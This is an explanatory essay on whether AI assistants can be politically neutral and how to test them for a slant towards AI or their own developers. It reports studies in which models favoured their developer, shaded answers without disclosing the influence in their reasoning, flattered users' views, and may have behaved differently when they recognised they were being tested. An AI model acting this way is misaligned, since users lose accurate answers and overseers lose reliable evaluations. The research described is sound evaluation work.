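Some of these arguments don't prove that neutrality is always impossible. Random variation between replies is not bias in Kelly's sense, because it isn't systematic. An assistant that values tolerance cannot be neutral between tolerance and intolerance, but it might still be neutral between people who want licences for advanced AI and people who don't. Fisher and colleagues accept that limited neutrality may be possible for anyone who grants values such as tolerance. The argument about silence is harder to answer, because refusing to discuss politics looks like the safest way to be neutral.

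The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Fisher and colleagues want developers to keep pursuing it, and they propose eight ways to approximate it. The table applies each of them to the question of whether governments should license advanced AI.

| Technique | What the user gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer | The user learns nothing |
| Avoidance | A related fact, such as what a licence is | It may frustrate the user, and the choice of fact can suggest a view |
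| Reasonable pluralism | All the reasonable views on licences | Replies get long, and someone has to decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | One view, labelled as one-sided | The view can still influence the user |
| Uniform neutrality | The same answer whoever asks | The answer ignores the user's situation, and may itself lean one way |
| Reflective neutrality | An answer that shares the user's leanings | It reinforces what the user already thinks |
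| System transparency | An answer from an assistant whose developer has published its leanings | Users can be influenced even when they know about the leanings |
| Neutrality through diversity | A choice of assistants with different leanings | It requires assistants that really differ, and users who know how |

A developer can't adopt all eight, because uniform neutrality requires the same answer for a supporter and an opponent of licences, while reflective neutrality requires different ones. Refusal can also create a bias that no single reply reveals. If an assistant declined to write speeches supporting licences but agreed to write ones opposing them, each refusal might look like caution, but the pattern would favour the opponents.

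### An answer that both sides accept

Stray defines the neutral answer to a controversial question as the one that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage approving on each side. Stray calls this maximum equal approval and describes it as a numerical version of Wikipedia's policy of writing from a neutral point of view. Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia, likewise holds that all sides should agree that a neutral text represents them fairly. He adds that readers should be unable to tell which side the author is on.

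Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, turn the definition into a formula. Let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the shares of the two sides that approve of answer y. First, discard every answer that could be replaced by one that pleases one side more and the other no less. The answers that remain form the Pareto frontier, P. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap in approval:

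$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in P} |s_1(y) - s_2(y)|$$

Here is how it works for the question about licences, with invented approval rates:

| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for licences | 82% | 35% | 47 |
| Argues against licences | 38% | 80% | 42 |
| Mostly describes the benefits of fast progress | 58% | 74% | 16 |
| Makes the best case for each side | 70% | 69% | 1 |
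| Declines to discuss it | 30% | 30% | 0 |

Declining to answer leaves the smallest gap between the two sides, but both sides prefer an answer that makes the best case for each, so declining is not on the frontier. The answer that makes both cases is therefore the neutral one.

This definition makes members of the public judges of the answer, which they are not in a comparison with polls, but it doesn't matter how many of them are on each side. Suppose 80% of people support licences. The one-sided answer for licences would please 0.8 × 82 + 0.2 × 35 = 72.6% of everyone, while the answer with both cases would please 69.8%. A developer who wanted to please the most people would take the majority's side, but one who followed Stray's definition would not. Stray and colleagues allow for a variant, though, in which each side's approval depends on its size.

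To find out whether such answers exist, they took 200 questions from Reddit posts, covering 20 American controversies such as abortion and gun control. Five models answered each question in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer, which had a paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about the trade-offs. Then 7,434 Americans gave their own position on four of the issues and rated one answer on each from 0 (strongly disapprove) to 1 (strongly approve), without knowing which model had written it.

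| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

On average, people liked the balanced answer almost as much as one that took their side. Grok's usual answer had an equally small gap, but both sides liked it less, and it was on the frontier for only 5% of the issues. The balanced answer was the neutral one on 60% of the issues by Stray's definition.

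Participants approved of the balanced answers only mildly, rating them a little below 0.75, which means "agree" on this scale. Some objected to hearing the other side at all, including one who wrote that there were no two sides to consider on school vouchers. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the one that took their side. The participants were Prolific volunteers, so the exact figures may not hold for the whole country.

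### False balance

Maximum equal approval can give the wrong result when one side is mistaken about a fact. Suppose a researcher uses it to choose an answer to the question "Do chatbots look up their replies in a database?" The two sides are people who believe they do and people who don't, and the approval rates are again invented.

| Answer | Believers who approve | Others who approve | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
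| "No", with nothing more | 40% | 90% | 50 |
| "No", with an explanation of why it can look that way | 60% | 86% | 26 |
| "Opinions differ", with a case for each view | 66% | 64% | 2 |

The last answer has the smallest gap, so it best fits the definition. But that answer is false balance, because the evidence is all on one side.

Stray and colleagues did not test cases like this, because they chose questions on which people disagree about values and not merely about facts. They suggest that the definition might favour accurate answers even on factual disputes, because an answer also needs the approval of the better-informed side. Here, if only 30% of the people who know how chatbots work approved of "opinions differ", its gap would be 36 points, and the definition would select the correct answer with an explanation instead. But the result would still depend on how strongly people object to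 a falsehood, when it should depend on the evidence. A developer therefore has to separate the factual part of a question from the part about values before looking for an answer that both sides accept.

Journalists have long argued about false balance. Al Jazeera Journalism Review criticizes David Jordan, the BBC's director of editorial policy, for saying that the BBC would need to address the flat-earth theory more if many people believed it. His remark is easier to defend if addressing a belief can include correcting it. Since 45% of American adults believe chatbots use a database, an assistant has more reason to bring up that mistake than one hardly anyone makes. The popularity of a belief can affect how much attention it deserves without affecting how well supported it is.

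Rules against one-sidedness can also backfire. The Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to give time to opposing views on controversial issues. According to Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, critics said the rule led networks to avoid such issues altogether, and regulators repealed it in 1987. A developer could respond similarly to a neutrality rule, by training its assistant to refuse controversial questions.

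Assistants can also treat a question of value as more open than it should be. Fisher and colleagues asked several models about principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and thought the models should answer directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of its replies and avoided the question in another 16.7%. GPT-4o answered directly 64.6% of the time, yet it presented several viewpoints on 99.3% of ordinary political questions, where the researchers wanted it to. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models. GPT-4o also labelled the replies, including its own, and a human check of a small sample found only 75% agreement with its labels.

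### A neutral assistant matches nobody

If an assistant takes no side, its answers will differ from those of any population that has a view. The representativeness score from the first section makes this precise. Suppose a poll offers two opposing answers with a middle one between them, and a share u of the public chooses the middle. A neutral assistant that always chooses the middle is one step away from everyone else, so the Wasserstein distance is 1 − u, and

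$$R = 1 - \frac{1-u}{2} = \frac{1+u}{2}$$

The assistant gets a perfect score only if u is 1, meaning nobody leans either way. Otherwise, its score depends only on the share of people who chose the middle. In 2026 Pew found far more concern than excitement about AI, and Fathom found the reverse. But among people who answered, similar shares chose the middle, 38% in Pew's poll and 36% in Fathom's, so the same neutral assistant would score 0.69 against Pew and 0.68 against Fathom.

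An assistant that always answered "more concerned than excited" would score 0.72 against Pew, slightly higher than the neutral one. A developer who used the score as a target would therefore have a reason to make the assistant take the majority's side. Even the people in the middle don't really match a neutral assistant, because they have mixed feelings about AI, whereas the assistant declines to favour either feeling.

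The same thing happens when researchers compare models with political parties. Before Sweden's election in September 2026, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* asked six models to write about 107 proposals. The researchers paired each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as essays, speeches and social media posts, and worded each pairing three ways, which produced 148,302 responses across the six models. Another model then rated each text on a scale from +2 (only the case for the proposal) to −2 (only the case against).

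For 97 of the proposals, the researchers compared each model's average rating with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The parties' positions came from online voter guides, which score them as −2, −1, +1 or +2, with no zero. A model that always wrote neutral text would therefore be at least 1 point from every party. It would be closest to whichever party most often gave mild answers, even though its text didn't favor that party's policies.

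All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, at average distances of 1.45 to 1.52. This is weak evidence of a preference, because no model's distances to the parties differed significantly after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. ChatGPT's model, which wrote mostly neutral text, was almost exactly as close to the Centre Party. The researcher Bastiaan Bruinsma says in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) that the models cannot be said to support any party.

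An average near the middle doesn't always mean the writing is neutral, either. Grok's average of −0.46 on whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender looks like mild opposition, but it combines 11 texts that gave only the case for the change, 20 that gave only the case against, and 43 in between. The other five models averaged +0.83, although the Social Democrats strongly opposed the proposal. Grok also took more conservative positions than the other models on several questions about migration and crime.

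One request that the study counts as neutral asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. This is a weakness, because the request already calls for one side. The researchers acknowledge that such wording may help explain why no model wrote mostly opposing texts on any of the 107 proposals. People have also not finished checking the ratings.

### What developers and governments ask for

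The current rules for assistants mostly call for objectivity, accuracy or ideological neutrality. Where public opinion matters at all, the relevant opinions are about what an assistant should do, not about the topic itself.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version balances a neutral political stance against helping the user explore ideas freely. In a summary of the principles, OpenAI says that its models should avoid steering users with an agenda and default to objectivity. Users can change that default. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists "Assume an objective point of view" in an earlier version as a user-level rule, which means that a user can explicitly override it. Someone who asks for a speech in favour of AI licences can therefore get one. The standard combines objectivity with the user's wishes,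 and neither requires the model to agree with a poll.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also test their models for political bias. According to Stray and colleagues, these tests measure only the slant between American liberals and conservatives, use no human ratings of the answers, and define key terms such as "balance" loosely. Westwood and colleagues had earlier asked people to rate answers, but the question was whether an answer favoured Democrats or Republicans.

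A test that compares Democrats with Republicans can miss a slant on AI. Suppose that half of each party supports AI licences. In the earlier example, 82% of supporters and 35% of opponents approved of the answer that argued for licences. Both parties would then approve of it at the same rate, 58.5%, and the test would find no slant even though the answer is completely one-sided. Stray and colleagues found that some real issues, such as labour unions and the death penalty, divide people along lines that have little to do with the liberal-conservative split.

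Stray and colleagues report that in July 2025 the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from all government contractors. Copying public opinion would be a poor way to meet this requirement. An assistant that told everyone AI is developing too fast would be taking a side, even though 64% of Americans hold that view.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, including its ban on deceiving consumers, takes a different approach. In July 2026 it proposed a *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which the Federal Register still listed as a proposal at the end of August. The FTC argues that people reasonably expect AI systems to aim for truthful and accurate answers, so a company may deceive them if it secretly steers its system towards some other goal. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged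 Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) quotes one of the FTC's examples, a company that trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct what the developer sees as historical injustices.

According to the law blog Inside Privacy (2026), the FTC says that errors caused by the limits of the technology generally don't raise the same concerns. A company may also avoid deception by telling users about its goals, as long as the disclosure is prominent and not buried in the terms of service.

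The FTC's standard is what a reasonable consumer expects from an assistant, so a developer could violate it by making its assistant mirror public opinion. Inside Privacy lists changing a model's outputs in response to political or public pressure among the practices that could cause concern. If a company secretly trained its assistant to repeat the most popular answer to factual questions, users who expected accuracy would not be getting it.

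The proposal is harder to apply to questions of value, where no answer is simply accurate. It also treats steering as a departure from what users expect, but every assistant's training has made some answers more likely than others. Without a more specific standard, it's difficult to tell which training choices distort an answer and which just make it more useful.

### When the developer has a side

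Developers have an obvious stake in disputes about AI, unlike most of the controversies they ask their assistants to handle neutrally. A licence requirement, a slowdown or a rule on training data would affect what a developer can build and how much it costs. The company that decides how an assistant discusses these policies is therefore a party to the dispute.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. On abortion, this goal probably favours balance, because a one-sided answer would offend many customers. On a bill that would let people sue AI companies, it could favour answers that make the bill look bad. This possible conflict doesn't prove that OpenAI's models give such answers, and separate evidence is needed to show whether assistants do favour AI.

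Comparing several assistants may not help much, because a range of assistants can provide neutrality only if their leanings differ. AI developers disagree about particular rules, but if someone asked five companies' assistants whether AI companies should need a licence, all five companies might be subject to that requirement.

An assistant could disclose the conflict of interest in its reply, for instance by noting that its developer would have to follow the proposed law. The developer could also publish its position on the law, any lobbying it has done, and any special instructions it gives the assistant about AI policy, since users normally can't see those instructions. In the *Model Spec*, OpenAI commits to being open about the important rules behind its models' behaviour. Fisher and colleagues propose a "Political Nutrition Label" that would describe a system's leanings and their likely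 sources, such as the training data and the people who evaluated the answers. For questions about AI, such a label could also list the developer's financial interests.

Under the FTC's proposal, a company would have to make clear that it was putting other objectives ahead of the ones users expect. A remark by the company's owner is not enough. Moa Johansson, one of the Swedish study's researchers, says Elon Musk has stated that he wants Grok to be more in line with his own political views, but many of Grok's users may never have heard this.

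Disclosing a bias also doesn't remove its influence. Fisher and colleagues cite experiments in which models affected people's political decisions even when they knew the models were biased.

Disclosing the developer's interest may also change how people judge a balanced answer. Participants in the study by Stray and colleagues did not know which model had written the text they rated. In the example about licences, 70% of supporters and 69% of opponents approved of the answer that made both cases. If supporters learned that the answer came from a company that would need a licence, their approval might fall to 55%, creating a 14-point gap for the same text. The developer should still disclose its interest, because supporters would otherwise be approving without knowing a relevant fact. Researchers who use this method on questions about AI should therefore tell participants who made the assistant.

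A judge who owns shares in a company is expected to recuse themselves from its case, and another judge takes over. If assistants recused themselves from every question about AI policy, there would often be no replacement. Users would lose a convenient source of information on a subject that affects them, and the silence would favour whichever side was already winning.

A narrower form of recusal would keep most of the benefit. The assistant could still correct factual errors and explain the arguments, but it would give no verdict on laws that would affect its developer, and would refer users to sources outside the industry. It would have to withhold verdicts that help the developer as well as those that hurt it, since withholding only the unfavourable ones would also be a bias.

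The developer could also recuse itself from part of the work by letting outsiders write the assistant's instructions on AI policy, choose the test questions, and recruit people from both sides to rate the answers. Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* argues that the evaluators of political answers should be independent of both the AI companies and the government. The government also has interests in AI. When the FTC (2026) announced its proposal, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the final policy would advance President Trump's goal of expanding American dominance in AI. A government with that goal is not a neutral judge of whether an assistant is too favourable to slowing AI down.

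## When is divergence a sign of bias?

A developer with a financial interest in AI could use this argument as an excuse. Whenever a study found its assistant more favourable to AI than the public, the company could reply that a gap is not automatically bias, because people get some facts wrong and differ in their values. Both points are true, but they would also be true if the assistant were biased towards AI, so they don't show that it is unbiased. A gap with the public is some evidence of bias, though usually weak, and other tests can provide much stronger evidence.

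### What a gap is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a probability after seeing new evidence. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that an assistant has a slant towards AI, meaning that its errors and omissions tend to make AI look better than it is. If it has one, a large gap with the public is 90% likely. But a large gap is also 60% likely without a slant, because public misconceptions, survey wording or a policy of not taking sides can each produce one. With these invented figures, the probability of a slant after the researcher finds a large gap is

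$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.27}{0.69} \approx 0.39$$

Out of 1,000 such assistants, 300 would have a slant, and 270 of those would show a large gap. Of the 700 without a slant, 420 would also show a large gap. Most of the assistants with a large gap would therefore have no slant.

Suppose the researcher instead runs a controlled test, using pairs of questions that are alike except that only one is about AI. The test detects a difference 80% of the time if there is a slant and 5% of the time if there is none.

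| Result | Chance with a slant | Chance without | Probability of a slant afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gap with the public | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| No large gap | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Controlled test finds a difference | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| Controlled test finds none | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

The results differ so much because a large gap is only 1.5 times as likely if the model is slanted as if it isn't, while a difference in the controlled test is 16 times as likely. A sceptic who initially put the chance of a slant at 10% would raise it to only 14% after seeing the gap, but to 64% after seeing a difference in the controlled test.

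More polls don't easily make up for this. Seven independent gaps would count for about as much as one controlled test, since 1.5<sup>7</sup> is about 17. But gaps in seven polls are rarely independent, because one public misconception or one tendency in the model can cause all of them.

### Salaries, degrees and recommendations

Trabelsi and colleagues looked for a slant towards AI without using an opinion poll. The latest version of their study covers 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

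They first asked each model 100 questions about what to study, which career to choose, where to invest and what kind of business to start. None of the questions mentioned AI, and each asked for a ranked list of five options. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, with an average rank of 1.2 when it did. It was in 99% of the lists about study and start-ups, 61% about careers and 41% about investments.

The researchers call this prominence rather than bias because no one knows how often AI should appear in such a list. The questions' wording may also have contributed. Every question asked for the top, best or most promising current options, and the researchers cite concurrent work in which such wording made models recommend AI more often.

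A model's salary estimates can be checked against records. US employers who want to hire skilled foreign workers on H-1B visas file applications that list the job's title, location and wage. Trabelsi and colleagues matched 1,002 applications for AI jobs with 1,002 for other jobs in the same year, occupation, state, industry and wage level, and asked 11 models to estimate each salary. The models overestimated by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the matched jobs. Because they tend to overestimate salaries, only the difference of 7.5 percentage points is evidence of a slant. All 11 models overestimated more for the AI jobs, by between 4.6 and 18.9 points.

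The AI jobs might still have differed from the others in ways the matching missed. The researchers therefore showed the models the details of each job in 495 matched pairs twice, once with the AI title and once with the other title. The AI title raised the models' pay estimates by 10.2%. The AI jobs in these pairs actually paid only about 2.7% more, so the estimates with the AI title were about 7.3% higher than the actual pay difference justified (1.102/1.027 ≈ 1.073).

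This experiment has two weaknesses. First, the researchers had too few jobs whose titles differed only by a term such as "AI", so they swapped whole titles, and other words in them may have affected the estimates. Second, the recorded figure is the prevailing wage, the usual pay for similar work in the area, and employers can pay more. If they exceed it by more for AI jobs, part of the apparent error is a correct guess about real pay. The matching makes this more of a concern, because occupation, place and level largely determine the prevailing wage.

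The third experiment avoids the problem by using numbers of degrees. The models estimated how many degrees a US college had awarded in a given programme and year, usually after being shown the previous year's number. The researchers compared 304 results for AI programmes with 304 for other computing programmes at similar institutions. Many programmes had awarded no degrees, so the researchers added one to both the estimate and the true number before dividing the estimate by the true number. An estimate of 12 for a programme that awarded 9 degrees gives 13/10, or 1.3. After adjustment for the previous year's numbers, this ratio was about 28% higher for AI programmes than for the others.

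Some of that difference arises because AI programmes are new and hard to predict. Among programmes with a record from the year before, the difference fell to 14.6%, and the margin of error almost included zero. All 11 models again erred in AI's favour, but chance could explain the result for five of them.

Errors that run in one direction are a sign of bias because ignorance alone would produce errors in both directions. The estimates would be too high even if the public were more enthusiastic about AI than the models are.

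### Do models prefer AI-written text?

A slant could also show in how models judge other people's work. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave five models pairs of texts, one written by a person and one by a model. The pairs covered 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and the models had to choose which product, paper or film to recommend.

The AI-written texts might have been better. To check, the researchers had 13 assistants choose between the same pairs, with six assistants for each kind of text, without telling them which texts were AI-written.

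| Share choosing the AI-written text | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Products, text by GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Papers, text by GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films, text by GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products, text by GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers, text by GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films, text by GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

Laurito and colleagues infer bias only where models chose the AI-written text more often than people did. This makes human preference the standard, but their sample was only six people, who may have missed real differences in quality.

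The product descriptions allow a better standard. Both texts in a pair describe the same product, so someone who cared only about the product would choose each text about half the time. By that standard, both groups are biased when GPT-4 wrote the AI text, the models by 39 points in favour of AI writing and the people by 14 points against it.

A model's tendency to pick the first text can hide part of its preference for AI-written text. Suppose a model picks the first text regardless of who wrote it in 80% of comparisons, and picks the AI-written text in 90% of the rest. If researchers show every pair in both orders, the model will pick the AI-written text 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58% of the time, which looks like a mild preference.

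A model that prefers AI-written text is not necessarily favouring its own. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed 21,828 choices that models made between human and AI text. For products, the models chose their own text over human text 78.8% of the time, and other models' text over human text 77.5% of the time. Across all three kinds of text studied, the extra preference for their own text was 1.9 percentage points, which chance could explain. The analysis would probably have detected a difference of 3.4 points or more.

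Żatuchin also cites earlier research in which models gave higher scores to text they could easily predict, whoever wrote it. Familiarity could therefore explain the preference even if the models don't view AI favourably. The preference could still harm people who write for themselves. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) point out in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* that models are increasingly involved on both sides of decisions such as hiring.

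### The developer against its rivals

Asking a model questions that differ in only one detail can reveal bias even when no one knows the right answer. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts in which a user mentions a possible investment in an AI company and asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. They changed only the company's name. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer, than when it was a rival. GPT models showed no such difference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave slightly higher probabilities when the company was Google, its developer.

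Suppose a model puts the chance of the bubble bursting at 30% when the user mentions investing in one company and 36% when the user mentions investing in another (invented figures). The chance doesn't depend on where this user invests, so at least one answer is wrong by 3 points or more, whatever the right estimate is. Subtracting one answer from the other cancels out the unknown standard, S in the earlier identity.

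Betley and colleagues found that the model sometimes took the question to be about the company the user named, which could be a reasonable reading. That reading cannot explain the answers to their second question, which asked for the probability that any company would reach AGI with language models. The user first quoted a tweet that argued language models will not lead to AGI and tagged an AI company. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 again gave answers that favoured Anthropic when the tweet tagged it, and mostly did not mention this influence in their reasoning.

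The results show that a model's answer to a question about AI's future can depend on something that should not affect it. They are not a fair ranking of companies, because the differences were often small and the researchers developed most of their tests on Claude models.

*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) compared how models discuss scandals at their own developers and at rival companies. The researchers gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories and asked questions such as whether the article was correct or how it reflected on the company. Other models scored the replies from 1 to 5 for language, content and completeness.

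Simply comparing how a company's models score its own scandals and its rivals' would be unfair to a company whose scandals were minor. Suppose its models give its own scandals an average score of 3.6 and its rivals' 3.0, where higher is more favourable to the company in the story. If everyone else's models give the same stories 3.2 and 3.0, then 0.2 of the 0.6-point difference comes from the stories themselves and the remaining 0.4 is favouritism. Finke and Casper's statistical model makes this kind of correction, and also allows for differences between questions and between the models that did the scoring.

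The study found that models from four companies favoured their own developers. The effect was largest for xAI, at 0.148 on a scale where 1 would mean wholly favourable replies about the developer and wholly unfavourable ones about everyone else. This is equivalent to about 0.6 points on the five-point scale. The figures were 0.082 for DeepSeek, 0.047 for Anthropic and 0.036 for OpenAI, while Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no clear effect. At each of the four companies, the newest model favoured its developer least. Developers may be reducing the problem, or newer models may be better at recognizing when they are being tested.

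Neither study could detect a slant that benefits the whole industry. A model that played down every AI company's scandals equally would show no favouritism towards its developer. To detect such a slant, a researcher has to compare AI with something else, as Trabelsi and colleagues did with jobs and degrees. A study of policy questions could compare AI with another technology of similar risk.

### Omissions on one side

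Finke and Casper's completeness score was meant to detect one-sided omissions. Betley and colleagues found an example in the Claude models' answers to a user who was considering a better-paid but less interesting job and asked for research on how much interesting work matters. The models' summaries supported leaving the current job more strongly when the offer came from Anthropic than when the user already worked there.

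The choice of papers contributed to this. Claude Fable 5 sometimes cited a paper on how people can reshape their jobs, which suggests that a dull job can be made less dull. How often it did so depended on which company the user would be joining. As with one-sided corrections, a fact-checker could approve every summary without noticing this difference.

Every answer leaves something out, so a missing fact is not in itself a sign of bias. To establish bias, a researcher has to show that the model includes facts of the same kind when they help AI or hurt a rival.

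### Tracing a slant to training

None of these results shows where a slant comes from. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest several possible causes: enthusiastic writing about AI in the training data, instructions that tell models they are AI assistants, and raters who prefer ambitious or agreeable answers. Finke and Casper consider three explanations for favouritism: the company may have intended it, the company may have caused it by accident (for instance, by training the model on its employees' writing), or the model may have developed it by itself. Neither team tested its explanations.

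One way to test whether further training has biased a model is to compare the model with its base version. Bladon and Bent (2026) did this in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, though for bias between countries and not about AI. They asked seven pairs of small models which of two countries had acted more justifiably in an invented dispute. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral, with odds equivalent to siding with China 46% of the time. After further training, the figure was 95%. Since both versions had the same pre-training, the difference must come from what Alibaba did afterwards.

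In six of the seven pairs, further training moved the model in the direction expected from its developer's home country or region. With only seven pairs, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance one time in eight, although the sizes of the shifts make chance a less likely explanation. Bladon and Bent also note that base models may have leanings that multiple-choice questions don't reveal. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) uses ten pairs of models to isolate the effect of further training on hiring decisions.

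Developers also use training to correct mistakes, so a change during training does not prove bias either. If training changed a model's output from the claim that chatbots look up their answers in a database to the claim that they don't, it would have removed an error. Comparing the base model with the trained version is most useful after another test has found a slant, since it can show which stage of development to investigate. Outsiders can do this only if the developer releases both versions. For most leading assistants, the company would have to run the comparison or give someone else access.

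### Testing one answer about AI risk

Suppose a user asks how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe, and an assistant replies:

> Half of AI researchers put the risk at 5% or less, and many worry more about problems such as misinformation. Leading developers test their models for dangerous abilities before release.

The reply's first sentence fits the surveys of researchers described earlier, and we will assume that its second is also true. If most of the public is more worried than the reply suggests, that difference alone is little evidence of whether the model is biased. The following tests would provide better evidence.

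**Direction of errors.** The reply contains no clear error, so the researcher needs to ask more questions. Suppose the assistant gets 20 factual questions about AI's risks and benefits wrong, and 15 of the errors make AI look better. If the errors were unrelated and equally likely to go either way, 15 or more would favour AI only about 2% of the time. But if 10 of the errors came from one outdated report, together they would be little more evidence of bias than a single error.

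A researcher can test for bias with matched cases. The researcher gives the assistant the same survey results in two conversations, saying in one that they concern AI and in the other that they concern engineered viruses. If the median risk estimate is 5%, half the respondents put the risk at 5% or less and half put it at 5% or more. An assistant that writes "5% or less" for AI and "5% or more" for viruses is presenting identical evidence differently. The researcher can also ask about safety testing at the assistant's developer and at a rival with the same record, then compare the answers.

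The reply leaves out the minority of researchers whose very high estimates raised the mean to 16.2%. To see whether the omission is one-sided, the researcher can ask the assistant about a benefit of AI that a minority of experts are extremely hopeful about. If the assistant mentions the hopeful minority but not the worried one, it is favouring AI.

If the base model gives both figures and the trained version gives only the median, the developer should check what its raters rewarded. The raters may have wanted shorter answers or disliked alarming ones.

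The assistant might pass all four tests. If it also reports only the median for viruses and for medical benefits, its answer is incomplete, but not because it favours AI. The same tests can reveal a slant against AI, such as regularly describing AI's risks more fully than those of other technologies.

### When agreement hides bias

A small gap also doesn't prove that a developer's assistant is fair, because an assistant can agree with the public when both make the same mistake or when two of its own errors cancel out. In Tao and colleagues' study, for example, the models that overstated both benefits and risks could have matched the teachers exactly on a single scale from negative to positive.

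Flattery can hide an assistant's bias when its answers are compared with a poll. On the simplified question of whether AI is developing too fast, 64% of the public say yes. An assistant that agrees with everyone would say yes to 64 users in 100 and no to the other 36. Its answers would match the poll, yet they would depend entirely on who was asking. Trabelsi and colleagues point out that training on human preferences rewards agreeable answers, so developers can produce this behaviour without meaning to.

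A researcher can detect flattery by asking the same factual question about a risk from AI after two openings, one from a user excited about AI and one from a user afraid of it. The assistant may reasonably change its tone or examples. But if it gives the first user a lower estimate of the risk than the second, it is biased by the standard of truth, because the risk is the same for both.

Agreement is even weaker evidence against a slant if the developer trained the assistant to match published polls. In the first example, finding no large gap lowered the probability of a slant from 30% to 10%, because a slant would usually have produced a gap. After such training, a close match might be 95% likely with or without a slant, so finding one would leave the probability at 30%. The assistant could still overestimate the salaries of AI jobs.
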